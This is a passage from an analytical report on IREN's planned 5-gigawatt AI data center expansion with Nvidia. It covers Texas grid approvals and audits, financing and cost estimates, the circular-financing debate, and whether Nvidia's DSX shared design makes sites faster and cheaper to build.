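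Base Load status matters partly because a project doesn't have to wait for the whole study. ERCOT originally had to deliver the results by 9 April 2027. Utility Dive's *ERCOT aims to complete Texas governor’s data center audit by December* (2026) reports that ERCOT's general counsel, Chad Seely, said in August that it would miss that date. He didn't give a new date. Even so, ERCOT expected six large Base Load projects to start drawing power in the first quarter of 2027, before the original deadline.

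Those projects go through a separate quarterly check of whether the grid stays stable as they connect. The deadline to enter was 1 August for projects starting in the first quarter of 2027 and 1 November for those starting in the second. If the pattern continues, a project planned for the fourth quarter, like the first buildings at Sweetwater, would need to enter by 1 May 2027. IREN hasn't said whether Sweetwater 1 still needs this check now that its substation is live. If it does, getting its final classification a few months late might not delay the first 300 megawatts.

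### The state audit

On 3 August, Governor Greg Abbott ordered the Public Utility Commission and ERCOT to audit every data center in the connection process. The Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit* (2026) says the agencies must finish the audit before any project moves forward, and ERCOT must refuse to connect projects that break the rules.

ERCOT had received requests for about 474 gigawatts, more than five times the highest demand it has ever recorded. About 90 percent of the requested power was for data centers. Many of the requests are probably speculative or duplicates, because a developer can apply in several places and build in one. Even a small fraction of the requested power would strain the grid. Joshua Rhodes, an energy expert at the University of Texas, said that keeping up with demand could mean quadrupling the grid within five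 years, which he considers unrealistic, according to The Dallas Focal's *ERCOT to Release Audit on AI Data Centers' Impact* (2026).

In response to the order, ERCOT paused the Batch Zero study and its approvals for data centers of 75 megawatts or more to start drawing power. The pause affected 17 large projects, mostly data centers, that had finished every other step and would eventually need about 6.6 gigawatts in total.

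The order applies to grid approvals and is "not a moratorium on data center development", according to Gibson Dunn, so IREN could keep building at Sweetwater. But a developer that doesn't know when it will get power may find it harder to borrow money or sign customers. *Texas Audit Could Delay 49.8 GW of Data Center Load* (Patel, 2026) reports an estimate by the research firm BNEF that the audit could cost projects up to $15 billion, or about $300 million per delayed gigawatt.

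The audit also requires each developer to report its tax breaks, owners, plans for generating its own power, water use and effects on neighbors. The waterless cooling in Nvidia's example site could help IREN on water use, but it uses more electricity on the hottest afternoons.

In September, Abbott went further and told the state's environmental agency to issue no permits for data center projects until developers had completed both ERCOT's audit and another by the Texas Water Development Board. This could affect construction directly, since equipment such as backup generators usually needs a permit for its exhaust. IREN didn't say which permits Sweetwater still needs in its September statement, which came out before this order.

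ERCOT planned to file its findings on 10 December 2026, before the commission's meeting on 17 December. It had not published them as of 7 December, so Sweetwater's status was still conditional.

### The next governor's moratorium

Gina Hinojosa defeated Abbott in the November election and will take office in January 2027. During the campaign, she promised an "immediate moratorium on data centers" until the state legislature passed new protections. She told a local television station that the moratorium would apply to "any new permits" (Bickerton, 2026, *Texas hits brakes on data centers*).

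That wording suggests that a developer could finish buildings that already have permits. The first 300 megawatts at Sweetwater may therefore be fairly safe, if IREN has the permits it needs. The later phases are at greater risk because IREN will probably need new permits for them.

Hinojosa's conditions are also harder to meet than Abbott's. His audits end once officials have collected and checked the information, while her moratorium would last until lawmakers act. She wants companies to hire licensed union workers, give up secret agreements, and prove that households won't pay more for electricity or water. She would also end subsidies and make water contracts unenforceable if they threatened a community's supply.

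The legislature's calendar could prolong the moratorium. Texas lawmakers normally meet only from January to about the end of May in odd-numbered years. If they passed her laws in spring 2027, the moratorium might last a few months. If they didn't, the next regular session would be in 2029, although a governor can call a special one sooner. By 2029, IREN hopes to be well into building the rest of Sweetwater.

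Public opinion gives Hinojosa little reason to back down from her promise. In an August poll of 1,200 registered Texas voters, 57 percent said they would oppose a data center in their community and 30 percent said they would support one. She could still compromise, since she has only made a campaign promise and data centers bring a lot of investment to the state.

Sweetwater and Childress make up 2,750 megawatts, or 55 percent of the May total. Childress is less exposed because its grid connection is already live and much of the work there is in existing buildings. Bickerton cites a Morgan Stanley analysis that named MARA Holdings, Cipher Digital, SEI and Galaxy Digital among the developers most exposed to Texas, but he doesn't list IREN. IREN could build at Kiowa and its foreign sites instead, although it doesn't expect Kiowa to start before 2028 either.

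### Has IREN delivered on time?

IREN's record is mixed. It energized the Sweetwater 1 substation on schedule and has delivered Horizon 1, its first large liquid-cooled building. In May, it said all four Horizon buildings for Microsoft were on track for the end of 2026.

By November, that schedule had slipped. EconoTimes' *IREN and Microsoft Revise Texas Data Center Schedule* (2026) reported that the two companies had changed the Texas project's schedule and that it might take weeks or months longer. In its November results, IREN gave no new date for Horizons 2 to 4 and moved its target of $4 billion in annualized revenue to early 2027.

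IREN blamed the delay on a customer's design change and supplier timing. The customer was probably Microsoft, given the report of a revised schedule. If so, IREN may not be at fault for that part of the delay, but it still has to wait for the revenue. Microsoft's contract is worth about $1.9 billion a year for four buildings, so each month without the last three postpones about $120 million in revenue.

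The new revenue target is hard to meet even with the extra time. IREN's AI revenue in the quarter to September was equivalent to $800 million a year, and it would have to grow fivefold within a few months. Horizons 2 to 4 would supply nearly half of the increase. Most of the rest would have to come from air-cooled GPUs in British Columbia and at Childress, and IREN can install those GPUs without finishing the Horizon buildings.

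A delay of a few months is common in large construction projects and would matter little to a plan that runs into the 2030s. The difference in scale is more worrying, because Horizon 1 draws up to 75 megawatts and 5 gigawatts would take 67 buildings of that size. Sweetwater's first phase is four times the size of Horizon 1, so it will be a better test of whether IREN can build large sites on time.

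Customers could also limit how much IREN builds. EconoTimes reported that Microsoft was reviewing projects with IREN and two other cloud companies, Nebius and Nscale. Microsoft was reportedly dropping some developments it considered risky and deciding whether to sign new cloud contracts. The report doesn't say that Microsoft plans to leave Childress, where it has a signed contract. But IREN will need several more contracts of that size to fill Sweetwater, and Microsoft may be less willing to sign one.

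## Who would pay for 5 gigawatts, and what does Nvidia gain?

Building and equipping all 5 gigawatts would cost roughly $130 billion to $220 billion. Customers' advance payments and loans could cover most of the computers, but IREN would still have to raise about $43 billion to $76 billion for the rest, and its shares were worth less than $6 billion in total in early December 2026. Nvidia has the right to buy $2.1 billion of IREN's shares, which would cover 1 to 2 percent of the total cost, but it has no reason to do so at the current share price.

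### What a gigawatt costs

IREN's orders are a good guide to the price of the computers. It agreed to buy about $5.8 billion of GPUs and other equipment from Dell for the Microsoft contract, according to *IREN Says New AI Cloud Customers Are Prepaying 90% of the Chips* (Ehsan, 2026). The four Horizon buildings have 200 megawatts of IT load, so the computers cost about $29 million per megawatt. The Dell order for Nvidia's contract comes to $27 million per megawatt.

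Newer machines probably cost more. IREN's finance chief, Anthony Lewis, gave the example of a five-year contract that pays $20 million a year per megawatt, with the customer prepaying half the cost of the GPUs. He said the GPUs would pay for themselves in about 18 months. If IREN keeps 86 percent of the revenue, its recent gross margin, and credits the prepayment evenly over five years, the cost C of the GPUs follows from:

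0.5C = 1.5 × (17.2 − 0.1C), so C ≈ $40 million per megawatt

This is a rough figure, because Lewis was giving an illustration and IREN might credit prepayments differently.

The table assumes that buildings and power equipment cost $10 million to $15 million per megawatt of IT load, a common range for liquid-cooled sites. The low case uses Horizon's ratio of gross power to IT load, and the high case uses a PUE of 1.25.

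| For 1 gigawatt of gross power | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| IT load | 667 MW | 800 MW |
| Computers | $19 billion | $32 billion |
| Buildings and power equipment | $7 billion | $12 billion |
| Total | $26 billion | $44 billion |
| **Total for 5 gigawatts** | **$130 billion** | **$220 billion** |

Phaidra's estimate of $50 billion per gigawatt is higher, but it fits this range if it refers to IT load. None of these figures includes the cost of replacing the GPUs, which an owner might do after about five years while keeping the building.

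### How IREN pays for a site

IREN raises money through customer prepayments, loans secured on GPUs, convertible notes and new shares. Microsoft prepaid 20 percent of its contract's value, about $1.9 billion. IREN then borrowed $3.6 billion at 6 percent interest, as The Energy Mag reported in August. The prepayment and loan together covered about 95 percent of the $5.8 billion equipment order. The loan was larger than IREN had expected. BitcoinMiningStock's *IREN Limited Q1 FY2026 Earnings Call* records a target of $2.5 billion, or perhaps $3 billion.

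**Prepayments** work when computing is scarce enough that customers will pay early to secure it. In November, IREN announced a five-year contract in which the customer is prepaying about 90 percent of the cost of the GPUs, though it didn't name the customer or give the contract's size. Co-CEO Daniel Roberts said customers with weaker credit tend to prepay more, presumably because lenders don't trust them to keep paying. A prepayment also reduces what the customer pays later, when IREN still has to supply the computing.

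**GPU loans** need a customer lenders trust, because the customer's rent repays the loan. If the customer stops paying, the lender can take the GPUs, so their resale value matters too. That value has held up so far. IREN recently rented out its older H100 GPUs at double their previous price, but a glut of computing capacity could quickly reverse this.

**Convertible notes** are loans that investors can exchange for shares at a fixed price. Investors accept low interest in return for the chance to profit if the shares rise. For example, a $1,000 note might convert into 40 shares at $25 each. At $14.48 a share, they are worth $579, so the investor would want the $1,000 back, and IREN would need the cash to repay it.

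Money raised by selling **new shares** never has to be repaid, but the sale reduces existing shareholders' part of the company. IREN's share count rose from 223 million in mid-2025 to 399 million, according to *Hold IREN Between $11.50 and $17* (Sirois, 2026). Raising $6 billion at $14.48 a share would take another 414 million shares, more than exist now. At $70 a share, it would take 86 million.

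Lewis said IREN aims to cover 90 percent of GPU costs with prepayments and loans. If it did that for all 5 gigawatts, it would still have to pay $43 billion in the low case and $76 billion in the high case for the other 10 percent and the buildings. That money would have to come from convertible notes, new shares, loans on the buildings and IREN's profits.

Profits may take a long time to contribute much. This is a rough estimate of the cash from the Microsoft contract, using IREN's target margin of 85 percent and assuming that it repays the loan evenly over five years:

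| | Five-year total |
|---|---|
| Contract value | $9.7 billion |
| Running costs | −$1.5 billion |
| Revenue that Microsoft has already prepaid | −$1.9 billion |
| Loan repayments | −$3.6 billion |
| Interest | −$0.6 billion |
| **Cash left for IREN** | **$2.1 billion** |

At the assumed prices, the four buildings would cost $2 billion to $3 billion, so the first contract would do little more than pay for them. IREN's profit depends heavily on what the buildings and the used GPUs earn after it ends. IREN forecast annual returns of 25 to 30 percent on its own money in this project, so it probably accounted for the buildings separately.

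### How much money IREN has

| | Amount |
|---|---|
| Nvidia's share right, if it buys every share | $2.1 billion |
| IREN's cash on 30 September 2026 | $3.5 billion |
| Money IREN still has to raise for its spending to June 2027 | $6 billion |
| Planned spending from October 2026 to June 2027 | $15 billion |
| Estimated cost of 5 gigawatts | $130 billion to $220 billion |

The spending figures come from Quartr's summary of IREN's November results, *IREN Q1 2027 earnings summary* (2026). IREN expects cash, committed GPU loans and prepayments to cover about $9 billion of the $15 billion. Funding for the other $6 billion depends on market conditions. IREN says it has fully funded the contracts behind its target of $4 billion in annualized revenue, so a shortfall would mainly affect what it builds next.

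In the quarter to September, IREN invested $5.1 billion, while its operations brought in $529 million in cash. Most of that cash probably came from customers paying in advance, because IREN made a net loss of $263 million, and adding back depreciation and share-based pay brings it only to about zero. Net debt (debt minus cash) rose from $216 million to $4.43 billion over the quarter.

Sirois puts total debt at $10.2 billion. Subtracting cash leaves $6.7 billion, well above the reported net debt, so Sirois's total probably includes leases or other obligations that IREN counts separately.

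### What the share right is worth at $14

IREN's shares closed at $18.03 on 5 November, according to Ehsan, after falling 17 percent that day. They were below $17 on 16 November, according to AktienCheck's *IREN Aktie* (2026), and Sirois gives a price of $14.48 on 7 December. The German-language article *IREN-Aktie* (2026) reports that they lost almost 80 percent of their value over October and November.

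Nvidia has the right to buy 30 million IREN shares at $70 each. If it bought them all now, it would pay $2.1 billion for shares worth $434 million. The share price would have to rise almost fivefold before buying at $70 made sense, so any holder of this right would wait.

The right still has some value because it lasts until 2031 and IREN's shares move a lot. The Black–Scholes formula, a standard way to price options, gives a value for the whole right of about $65 million if volatility, the size of the shares' usual movements, is 60 percent, and about $205 million if it is 100 percent. Both figures assume 4.4 years left and an interest rate of 4 percent. The condition that IREN must first deploy GPUs should lower them.

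Nvidia would normally use its right to buy IREN shares at $70 only when they trade above that price. IREN could then easily raise money by selling shares to other investors, probably for more than $70. The right therefore gives IREN no protection when its share price is low and lenders are nervous.

### What Nvidia gains

Nvidia would gain mainly from sales. In the estimate above, computers for 5 gigawatts cost $97 billion to $160 billion, and much of that would go to Nvidia. Horizon's equipment cost about $76,000 per GPU. At that price, the 600,000 GPUs needed for Nvidia to use its full right to buy IREN shares would cost about $46 billion, including the parts that other companies make.

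Smaller cloud companies such as IREN mostly depend on Nvidia for AI chips, while Google, Amazon and Microsoft buy Nvidia's GPUs but also design their own chips. Nvidia benefits if the smaller companies have the land and power to keep buying, and it would also profit from its right to buy IREN shares if IREN did very well. Nvidia announced no payment for that right, so it risks little if IREN does badly.

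### Is this circular financing?

Critics of AI investment use "circular financing" for deals in which a supplier supports a customer that buys its products. In IREN's case, the money moves like this:

1. IREN orders $1.6 billion of equipment from Dell, including Nvidia's GPUs.
2. Dell buys the GPUs from Nvidia, which records a sale.
3. IREN installs them at Childress.
4. Nvidia pays IREN $3.4 billion over five years to use them.

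Nvidia receives its revenue before it pays the rent. Its accounts would show strong demand for GPUs, although some of that demand comes from Nvidia itself.

The more serious concern is IREN's borrowing. Lenders trust Nvidia to pay its rent, so its contract helps IREN borrow to buy Nvidia's GPUs. If demand for AI computing fell, Nvidia would sell fewer GPUs while still owing rent on ones it might not need. Smaller customers might stop paying, and the GPUs that secure IREN's loans would lose value. All of this could happen at once, so lenders might be less protected than they thought.

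The Bank of England raised this concern about the whole industry in late November. According to Reuters, its Financial Stability Report called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and warned that stress in one area was more likely to spread. Equipment makers such as Lucent and Nortel set a precedent in the telecoms boom of the late 1990s, when they lent customers money to buy their products. Many of those customers failed, and the suppliers lost the loans and the sales.

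Nvidia rejects the comparison. In a memo to analysts in November 2025, it said that, unlike Lucent, it doesn't rely on financing its customers to increase its revenue. IREN's figures partly support that:

- Nvidia's contract is about 17 percent of IREN's $20.3 billion of contracted future revenue. Microsoft accounts for about half.
- Nvidia has a use for the computing. On the May results call, IREN said that Nvidia would run its own internal work on these machines, according to MarketBeat's *IREN Q3 2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026).
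- Other customers are paying in advance and at rising prices. The Energy Mag reported negotiations at about $25 million a year per megawatt of IT load, compared with $9.5 million in Microsoft's 2025 contract.

The last point is good evidence of real demand, but Nvidia has also invested in Cohere, Perplexity and Figure AI, which all rent from IREN, so some of the money they pay IREN may have come from Nvidia.

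| Feature of the deal | Does it fit the charge? |
|---|---|
| Nvidia rents back GPUs that IREN buys | Yes, for 60 MW |
| Nvidia's contract makes it easier for IREN to borrow | Yes |
| Nvidia's share right grows as IREN deploys GPUs | Partly, since it rewards Nvidia and gives IREN no cash |
| Nvidia gives IREN money to buy GPUs | No, unless it pays its rent in advance |
| IREN depends on Nvidia for most of its revenue | No |

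The charge of circularity fits the $3.4 billion contract reasonably well but hardly applies to the share right. The 5-gigawatt plan can't be circular yet because no money has changed hands under it. It would become circular if Nvidia rented much of the new capacity or guaranteed IREN's loans.

### How the deal compares with CoreWeave's and Nebius's

Nvidia made similar announcements with two of IREN's competitors earlier in 2026, and both companies got money from it.

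| | CoreWeave | Nebius | IREN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced | January 2026 | March 2026 | May 2026 |
| Nvidia's investment | $2 billion | $2 billion | Nothing yet, up to $2.1 billion |
| Capacity named | More than 5 GW | More than 5 GW | Up to 5 GW |
| Date | By 2030 | By the end of 2030 | None |
| When Nvidia pays | When the share purchase closes | When the investment closes | Only if it uses its right |

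IREN has the weakest terms of the three. CoreWeave and Nebius could spend Nvidia's money on construction regardless of what happened to their shares afterwards. Nvidia also agreed in September 2025 that, through April 2032, it would buy computing capacity that CoreWeave can't sell to others. The charge of circular financing fits that agreement better than anything Nvidia has announced with IREN.

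Nvidia named about 5 gigawatts and about $2 billion for each of the three companies, which suggests a standard package more than a separate judgment of what each can build. At $26 billion to $44 billion per gigawatt, 15 gigawatts would cost $390 billion to $660 billion, and the companies would seek much of it from the same lenders and investors. Their shares already tend to fall together. On 24 November, IREN dropped 15 percent, CoreWeave 14 percent and Nebius 13 percent (Moadel, 2026, *IREN Sinks 15%, CoreWeave Tumbles 14% as Neocloud Stocks Backtrack Monday's Rally*). If investors lose confidence in companies like these, IREN could struggle to raise money even if it finishes its buildings on time.

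## Does a shared design make large sites faster and cheaper to build?

A shared design probably helps, but no company that has adopted DSX has published how long a finished site took to build or what it cost. Experience with nuclear plants suggests that repetition helps when the same builder reuses the same design, whereas Nvidia is offering one design to many builders. The longest delays come from the grid, scarce equipment and permits, which a design can do little about.

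### How repetition should save time and money

A developer that builds the same hall twice can reuse the drawings, calculations and test procedures. It can order switchgear for ten halls in one contract, and if a delivery to one site is late, it can borrow identical parts from another. Crews also make fewer mistakes as they repeat the same installation work.

DSX POD, the containerized version of DSX, also lets factory workers assemble and test the machines while crews at the site prepare foundations and power. On a conventional site, according to Nvidia (2026), teams install the racks and cables before they test the network and the cluster, so a delay in one step holds up the next. Nvidia doesn't require containers for DSX and expects conventional construction to remain common.

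Engineers often describe the effect of practice with a learning curve, in which each doubling of the number built cuts the cost by a fixed percentage. If that percentage were 10:

cost of building n = cost of the first × 0.9^(log₂ n)

IREN's 5 gigawatts would take 19 buildings the size of Nvidia's 263-megawatt example, and the 19th would cost 64 percent as much as the first. If five companies instead built four each and learned nothing from one another, each company's fourth building would cost 81 percent as much as its first. The benefit of a shared design therefore depends heavily on whether companies learn from one another.

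Construction also costs less than the computers. Trane and Eaton say their joint DSX design could cut installation costs by up to 30 percent and copper use by up to 80 percent compared with conventional low-voltage designs, though Data Center Frontier notes that these are vendors' projections. Buildings and power equipment cost roughly $7 billion to $12 billion per gigawatt, so even cutting that entire cost by 30 percent would save $2.1 billion to $3.6 billion, or about 8 percent of the total cost including computers. At IREN's recent prices, the same gigawatt would earn $1.1 billion to $1.3 billion a month, so opening two or three months earlier would be worth about as much as that saving.

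Lenders might prefer a familiar design too. Banks lend readily against common airliners because another airline can fly the plane if the first one fails, and a standard data hall should likewise be easier to rent to a new tenant. In August 2026, Nvidia announced agreements with six investment firms, including BlackRock and KKR, that aim to raise more than $500 billion from outside investors for AI infrastructure. *NVIDIA Pushes the AI Factory From Rack to Asset Class* (Vincent, 2026) connects the initiative with an argument for treating computing as infrastructure. But GPUs may be obsolete in five years, much sooner than an airliner, which can fly for 25. Microsoft's contract also backed IREN's largest GPU loan and probably mattered more to lenders than the building's design.

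### What nuclear plants and earlier data centers show

Nuclear plants are a useful comparison because they are large, slow to build and come in both repeated and one-off designs. In *Nuclear reactors' construction costs* (2015), Berthélemy and Escobar Rangel compared French and American reactors and found that construction took less time when fewer different designs were being built at once. Experience with a design also made later reactors cheaper, but the effect was significant only when the same engineering firm was in charge.

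However, *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (Eash-Gates et al., 2020) found that later American nuclear plants of a standard design cost more than the first ones. Over half of the rise in costs between 1976 and 1987 came from factors outside the reactor hardware, such as supervising workers.

In France, one utility managed nearly all the reactor projects, while American utilities hired many firms. DSX looks more like the American case, because IREN, Nscale and other developers each choose their own engineers and contractors. Suppliers such as Jacobs and Vertiv could still apply lessons from one project to the next. Data centers are also simpler than reactors and less heavily regulated, so their costs are less likely to rise in the same way.

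Some of the fastest-built AI data centers don't use DSX. Amazon put up seven buildings to the same design on farmland at New Carlisle, Indiana, in about a year and equipped them with its own Trainium chips. In 2024, xAI converted a disused factory in Memphis and got 100,000 Nvidia GPUs running there in 122 days. Both companies spent heavily to go faster. A fair test of DSX would compare it with projects like these as well as with ordinary data centers.

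### What DSX's adopters have built

| Adopter | Site and size | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia and Digital Realty | Research center in Manassas, Virginia, size not known | Nvidia's test site for DSX |
| Switch | 2 GW in Georgia | Combines the DSX blueprint with Switch's own design |
| Nscale and Caterpillar | 1.35 GW of computing in West Virginia | Site preparation from April 2026 |
| Lancium | Over 15 GW of land with power | 4 GW leased, but no DSX total announced |
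| Cloverleaf | No size announced | Plans to use DSX when designing sites |
| Eight companies in Australia, including IREN | Up to 2 GW by 2027 | Announced in September 2026 |
| CoreWeave, Firmus, Nscale and Google Cloud | Europe, no size announced | Planning to adopt DSX |

At the launch in October 2025, Nvidia called the work at Manassas a "scalable, repeatable recipe" and said that prefabricated modules significantly reduce build time, but it gave no figures for either claim. Manassas is a research center, so it is a poor guide to how long a gigawatt site would take to build.

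Switch had its own standard campus design before DSX. Its technology chief says the software that runs its campuses is built for "every generation of NVIDIA reference design". That makes Switch's sites compatible with DSX, but it would be hard to tell how much of any saving came from Nvidia's design.

DSX can't explain how quickly Crusoe built the first buildings at the 1.2-gigawatt Stargate site in Abilene. The developer broke ground there in June 2024 and began receiving Nvidia racks about a year later, before Nvidia announced DSX. Tom's Hardware linked DSX to the site, perhaps because Jensen Huang highlighted the Switch and Abilene projects when he introduced DSX, as Data Center Richness reported. Nvidia could have used lessons from Abilene in DSX, and later buildings there could use some DSX software.

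The West Virginia site will be a better test. Nscale describes it as the first large commercial rollout of the Vera Rubin DSX design, with about 430,000 GPUs, according to The Next Web's *Nscale signs 1.35GW Microsoft LOI for a West Virginia AI campus* (2026). The 1.35 gigawatts in the letter of intent works out to 226 kilowatts per 72-GPU rack. This is almost exactly Nvidia's planning figure, so the 1.35 gigawatts probably covers only the GPU racks. Nscale expects to have 2 gigawatts of its own generating capacity by the first half of 2028.

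Nscale's schedule isn't unusually fast. Site preparation began in April 2026, according to Cleanview, which tracks data center projects. Microsoft's first computing capacity is due in late 2027, about 20 months later, according to Measured AI's *Microsoft's Monarch Option*. That is within the usual 18 to 36 months for a data center and slower than Abilene, although Nscale also has to build a gas power plant.

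The plan isn't firm either, because Microsoft, the only customer for the first phase, has signed only a letter of intent (Nscale, 2026). Measured AI says Amazon, Meta and Fluidstack reportedly looked at the site before Nscale bought it, but none made a deal.

Most other adopters use only parts of DSX. GamesBeat's *Nvidia DSX gives infrastructure builds a formula to create AI factories* reported at the platform's launch in May that eight cloud companies were "deploying" the Sim, MaxLPS and OS products. Gibson (2026) reported in *Nvidia focuses on water and power consumption with DSX platform* that by October six of the eight, including IREN, were "exploring" MaxLPS. Exploring normally comes before deploying, so the May announcement probably overstated their progress.

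One of them, Lambda, reported that in a small trial of MaxLPS it fitted 19 percent more GPUs within the same power budget and got 24 percent more output. The trial tested how a data center runs and did not measure how quickly one can be built.

The DSX POD containers due in early 2027 will each hold seven Vera Rubin racks and take 800-volt direct current, according to ServerNews' *NVIDIA научилась разворачивать ИИ-ЦОД за две недели вместо полугода* (2026). A gigawatt site with about 3,170 racks would need about 450 containers, plus equipment to supply the 800 volts. Nvidia is aiming at customers who want hundreds of megawatts quickly, but analysts at the research firm IDC expect smaller uses, such as government projects that need physically separate machines. *Nvidia DSX POD targets AI factories* (Chang, 2026) notes that Microsoft and Amazon introduced modular data centers earlier, for different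 markets.

### Which delays can a design remove?

| Cause of delay | How a shared design could help | What it leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Grid approval | Developers start from a tested technical model | Full transmission lines |
| Transformers and turbines | Developers order common sizes early and move them between sites | Limited factory output |
| Labor | Factories do more of the assembly | Substations, foundations and final connections |
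| Permits and local opposition | Dry coolers reduce water use | Noise, land use and consent |
| Customers' changes | Customers choose from tested options | Large customers with their own standards |

Simplifying grid approval may be the cheapest way a shared design could help. Most of the grid models that Texas developers submitted failed ERCOT's first review. If Nvidia supplied a model that ERCOT had already accepted, each DSX developer could adapt it instead of starting from scratch. However, the model couldn't add capacity to a full transmission line. In March, Nvidia said that projects totaling more than 200 gigawatts were waiting for US grid connections and that the backlog of energy equipment was over $300 billion.

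Common sizes would help modestly with transformers. A developer that uses the same transformer everywhere can order several before it knows which site will get its permits first. But if every developer wants that size, they all join the same queue. A shared layout also doesn't increase the number of turbines that manufacturers can deliver.

Nvidia evidently expects the shortage of skilled workers to continue despite factory assembly. It plans a pilot with a local branch of the electricians' union IBEW that would train about 6,000 electricians and 2,400 apprentices in its first year, according to *黄仁勋缺席华盛顿GTC，英伟达高管力推“14天建成数据中心”* (陈, 2026).

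A standard design gives developers a reason to refuse late changes, though they may not be able to refuse their largest customer. A customer's design change contributed to IREN's delay at Childress, and that customer was probably Microsoft, which has its own data center designs. Nvidia can also cause changes when a new rack needs more power than developers planned for.

### Does DSX tie builders to Nvidia?

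Nvidia designs the GPUs, racks and network that DSX is built around, and decides when to release each new version. Its DSX Ready requirements for batteries and liquid cooling apply even to suppliers as large as Tesla and Hitachi Energy, according to *NVIDIA's DSX Ready Brings Power and Cooling Into the AI Factory Blueprint* (Vincent, 2026). Nvidia has also invested in Lancium, whose chief executive says every campus in its portfolio will use Nvidia's technology. A builder that commits to DSX has little bargaining power over the price of its most expensive equipment.

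Nvidia says builders can use as many or as few components as they need, and DSX Exchange, for example, doesn't require Nvidia GPUs. Nvidia also calls DSX a "common design standard" that spares suppliers from custom integration work, which could benefit a pump maker no matter who makes the chips.

Replacing Nvidia's racks with AMD's would test both arguments. AMD's Helios rack, which it announced in 2025, also holds 72 liquid-cooled GPUs. It is twice as wide as a normal rack and weighs nearly 7,000 pounds, compared with 4,000 for Nvidia's. The table shows what an owner would probably have to do to a finished DSX hall:

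| Part of the site | Change needed for AMD's racks |
|---|---|
| Land, substation and 34.5-kilovolt cables | None |
| Outdoor coolers and main pipes | None, if the racks accept equally warm coolant |
| Row power and coolant distribution | New connections, perhaps different capacity |
| Rack positions and aisle enclosures | New layout for double-width racks |
| Links between GPUs in a rack | Replaced along with the racks |
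| Network between racks | New adapters and settings, though the fiber and some Ethernet switches could stay |
| DSX Exchange | New links to AMD's management software |
| MaxLPS, Mission Control and GPU fault detection | AMD's or another supplier's software |
| Customers' programs | Testing, and sometimes rewriting |

The owner could keep the parts that take longest to get, including the grid connection. It would have to replace the computers, which make up nearly three quarters of a site's cost, and might lose months of revenue while crews rebuilt the rows. A developer could avoid some of this by leaving space for wider racks from the start.

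Customers' programs may be the hardest part to change, because many AI programs rely on CUDA, Nvidia's software for programming GPUs. They would tie customers to Nvidia even in a building that didn't use DSX. DSX adds to that dependence mainly inside the data hall and in the operating software. IREN rents machines to customers who often ask for Nvidia GPUs, so it probably gives up less by following DSX than a company with its own chips would.

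### Open Compute and the largest companies' own designs

Facebook, now Meta, started the Open Compute Project in 2011 to publish designs for servers, racks, power and cooling that anyone can use. Competing companies write the specifications together, whereas Nvidia controls DSX and limits who can read its detailed documents. Facebook said its first data center with Open Compute designs was 38 percent more energy-efficient and 24 percent cheaper to build and run than its existing ones. Those figures measure the benefit of a better design more than the benefit of repeating it.

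The two approaches overlap. In 2024, Nvidia contributed parts of its GB200 NVL72 rack design to the project. Microsoft, Meta and Google have used the project to work on a separate power rack that supplies direct current at ±400 volts. Google said in 2025 that this would support racks of up to 1 megawatt.

In a ±400-volt system, one conductor is 400 volts above ground and another is 400 volts below it. The difference is 800 volts, so a rack draws the same current as in Nvidia's 800-volt design. Insulation is easier because each conductor stays within 400 volts of ground in normal use. Suppliers could probably make similar converters for both systems, but they would have to match the grounding and safety equipment to each, so a rack built for one may not work safely on the other.

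The largest cloud companies build enough to repeat designs of their own:

- **Google** reported in 2025 that it had used liquid cooling at gigawatt scale for its own TPU chips, with about 99.999 percent uptime over seven years. DSX has no comparable record. Google Cloud's plan to adopt DSX in Europe probably concerns the Nvidia GPUs it rents out.
- **Microsoft** puts GPUs on two floors in its Fairwater data centers to shorten the cables between them. In Atlanta, it left out backup generators and batteries for the GPUs, much as DSX does.
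- **Meta** began putting some GPUs in large tents in 2025, because it could put them up faster than permanent buildings.
- **Amazon** designs both its chips and its buildings. It also developed cooling equipment that lets it install Nvidia's liquid-cooled racks in halls meant for air cooling.

These companies have large engineering teams and can spread the cost of a design over dozens of buildings. DSX should help smaller developers such as IREN more, because they would otherwise have to pay for much of that engineering themselves.

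### When one flaw repeats at every site

A mistake in a shared design can affect every site that copies it. For example, after the French utility EDF found cracks in the pipes of a nuclear reactor at Civaux in late 2021, it shut down other reactors of the same type and inspected similar ones. French nuclear output fell by 23 percent in 2022 because of these shutdowns and other maintenance.

AI companies have had smaller versions of the same problem. In late 2022, Meta paused several data center projects because its standard building design didn't suit AI. In 2024, a design flaw in Nvidia's Blackwell chips reduced the number of working chips its manufacturer could produce, which delayed deliveries to many customers at once. DSX could extend this risk from chips to pumps, power controls and software.

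A shared design flaw is most worrying where it affects the grid. On 10 July 2024, a power line fault in northern Virginia caused a series of voltage dips. The protection systems at about 60 data centers reacted by switching to backup power almost simultaneously, which removed 1,500 megawatts of demand from the grid. If several gigawatts of DSX sites in Texas used identical protection settings, one badly chosen value could disconnect them all at once.

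Shared designs also make flaws easier to fix, because engineers can find the cause once and send the correction to every owner. Site operators can limit the damage from a shared flaw by installing new software at one site first and asking the grid operator to check the protection settings of all nearby sites together. IREN's sites will probably follow several versions of DSX, which would reduce the chance of one flaw affecting them all but give its crews less practice with each version.
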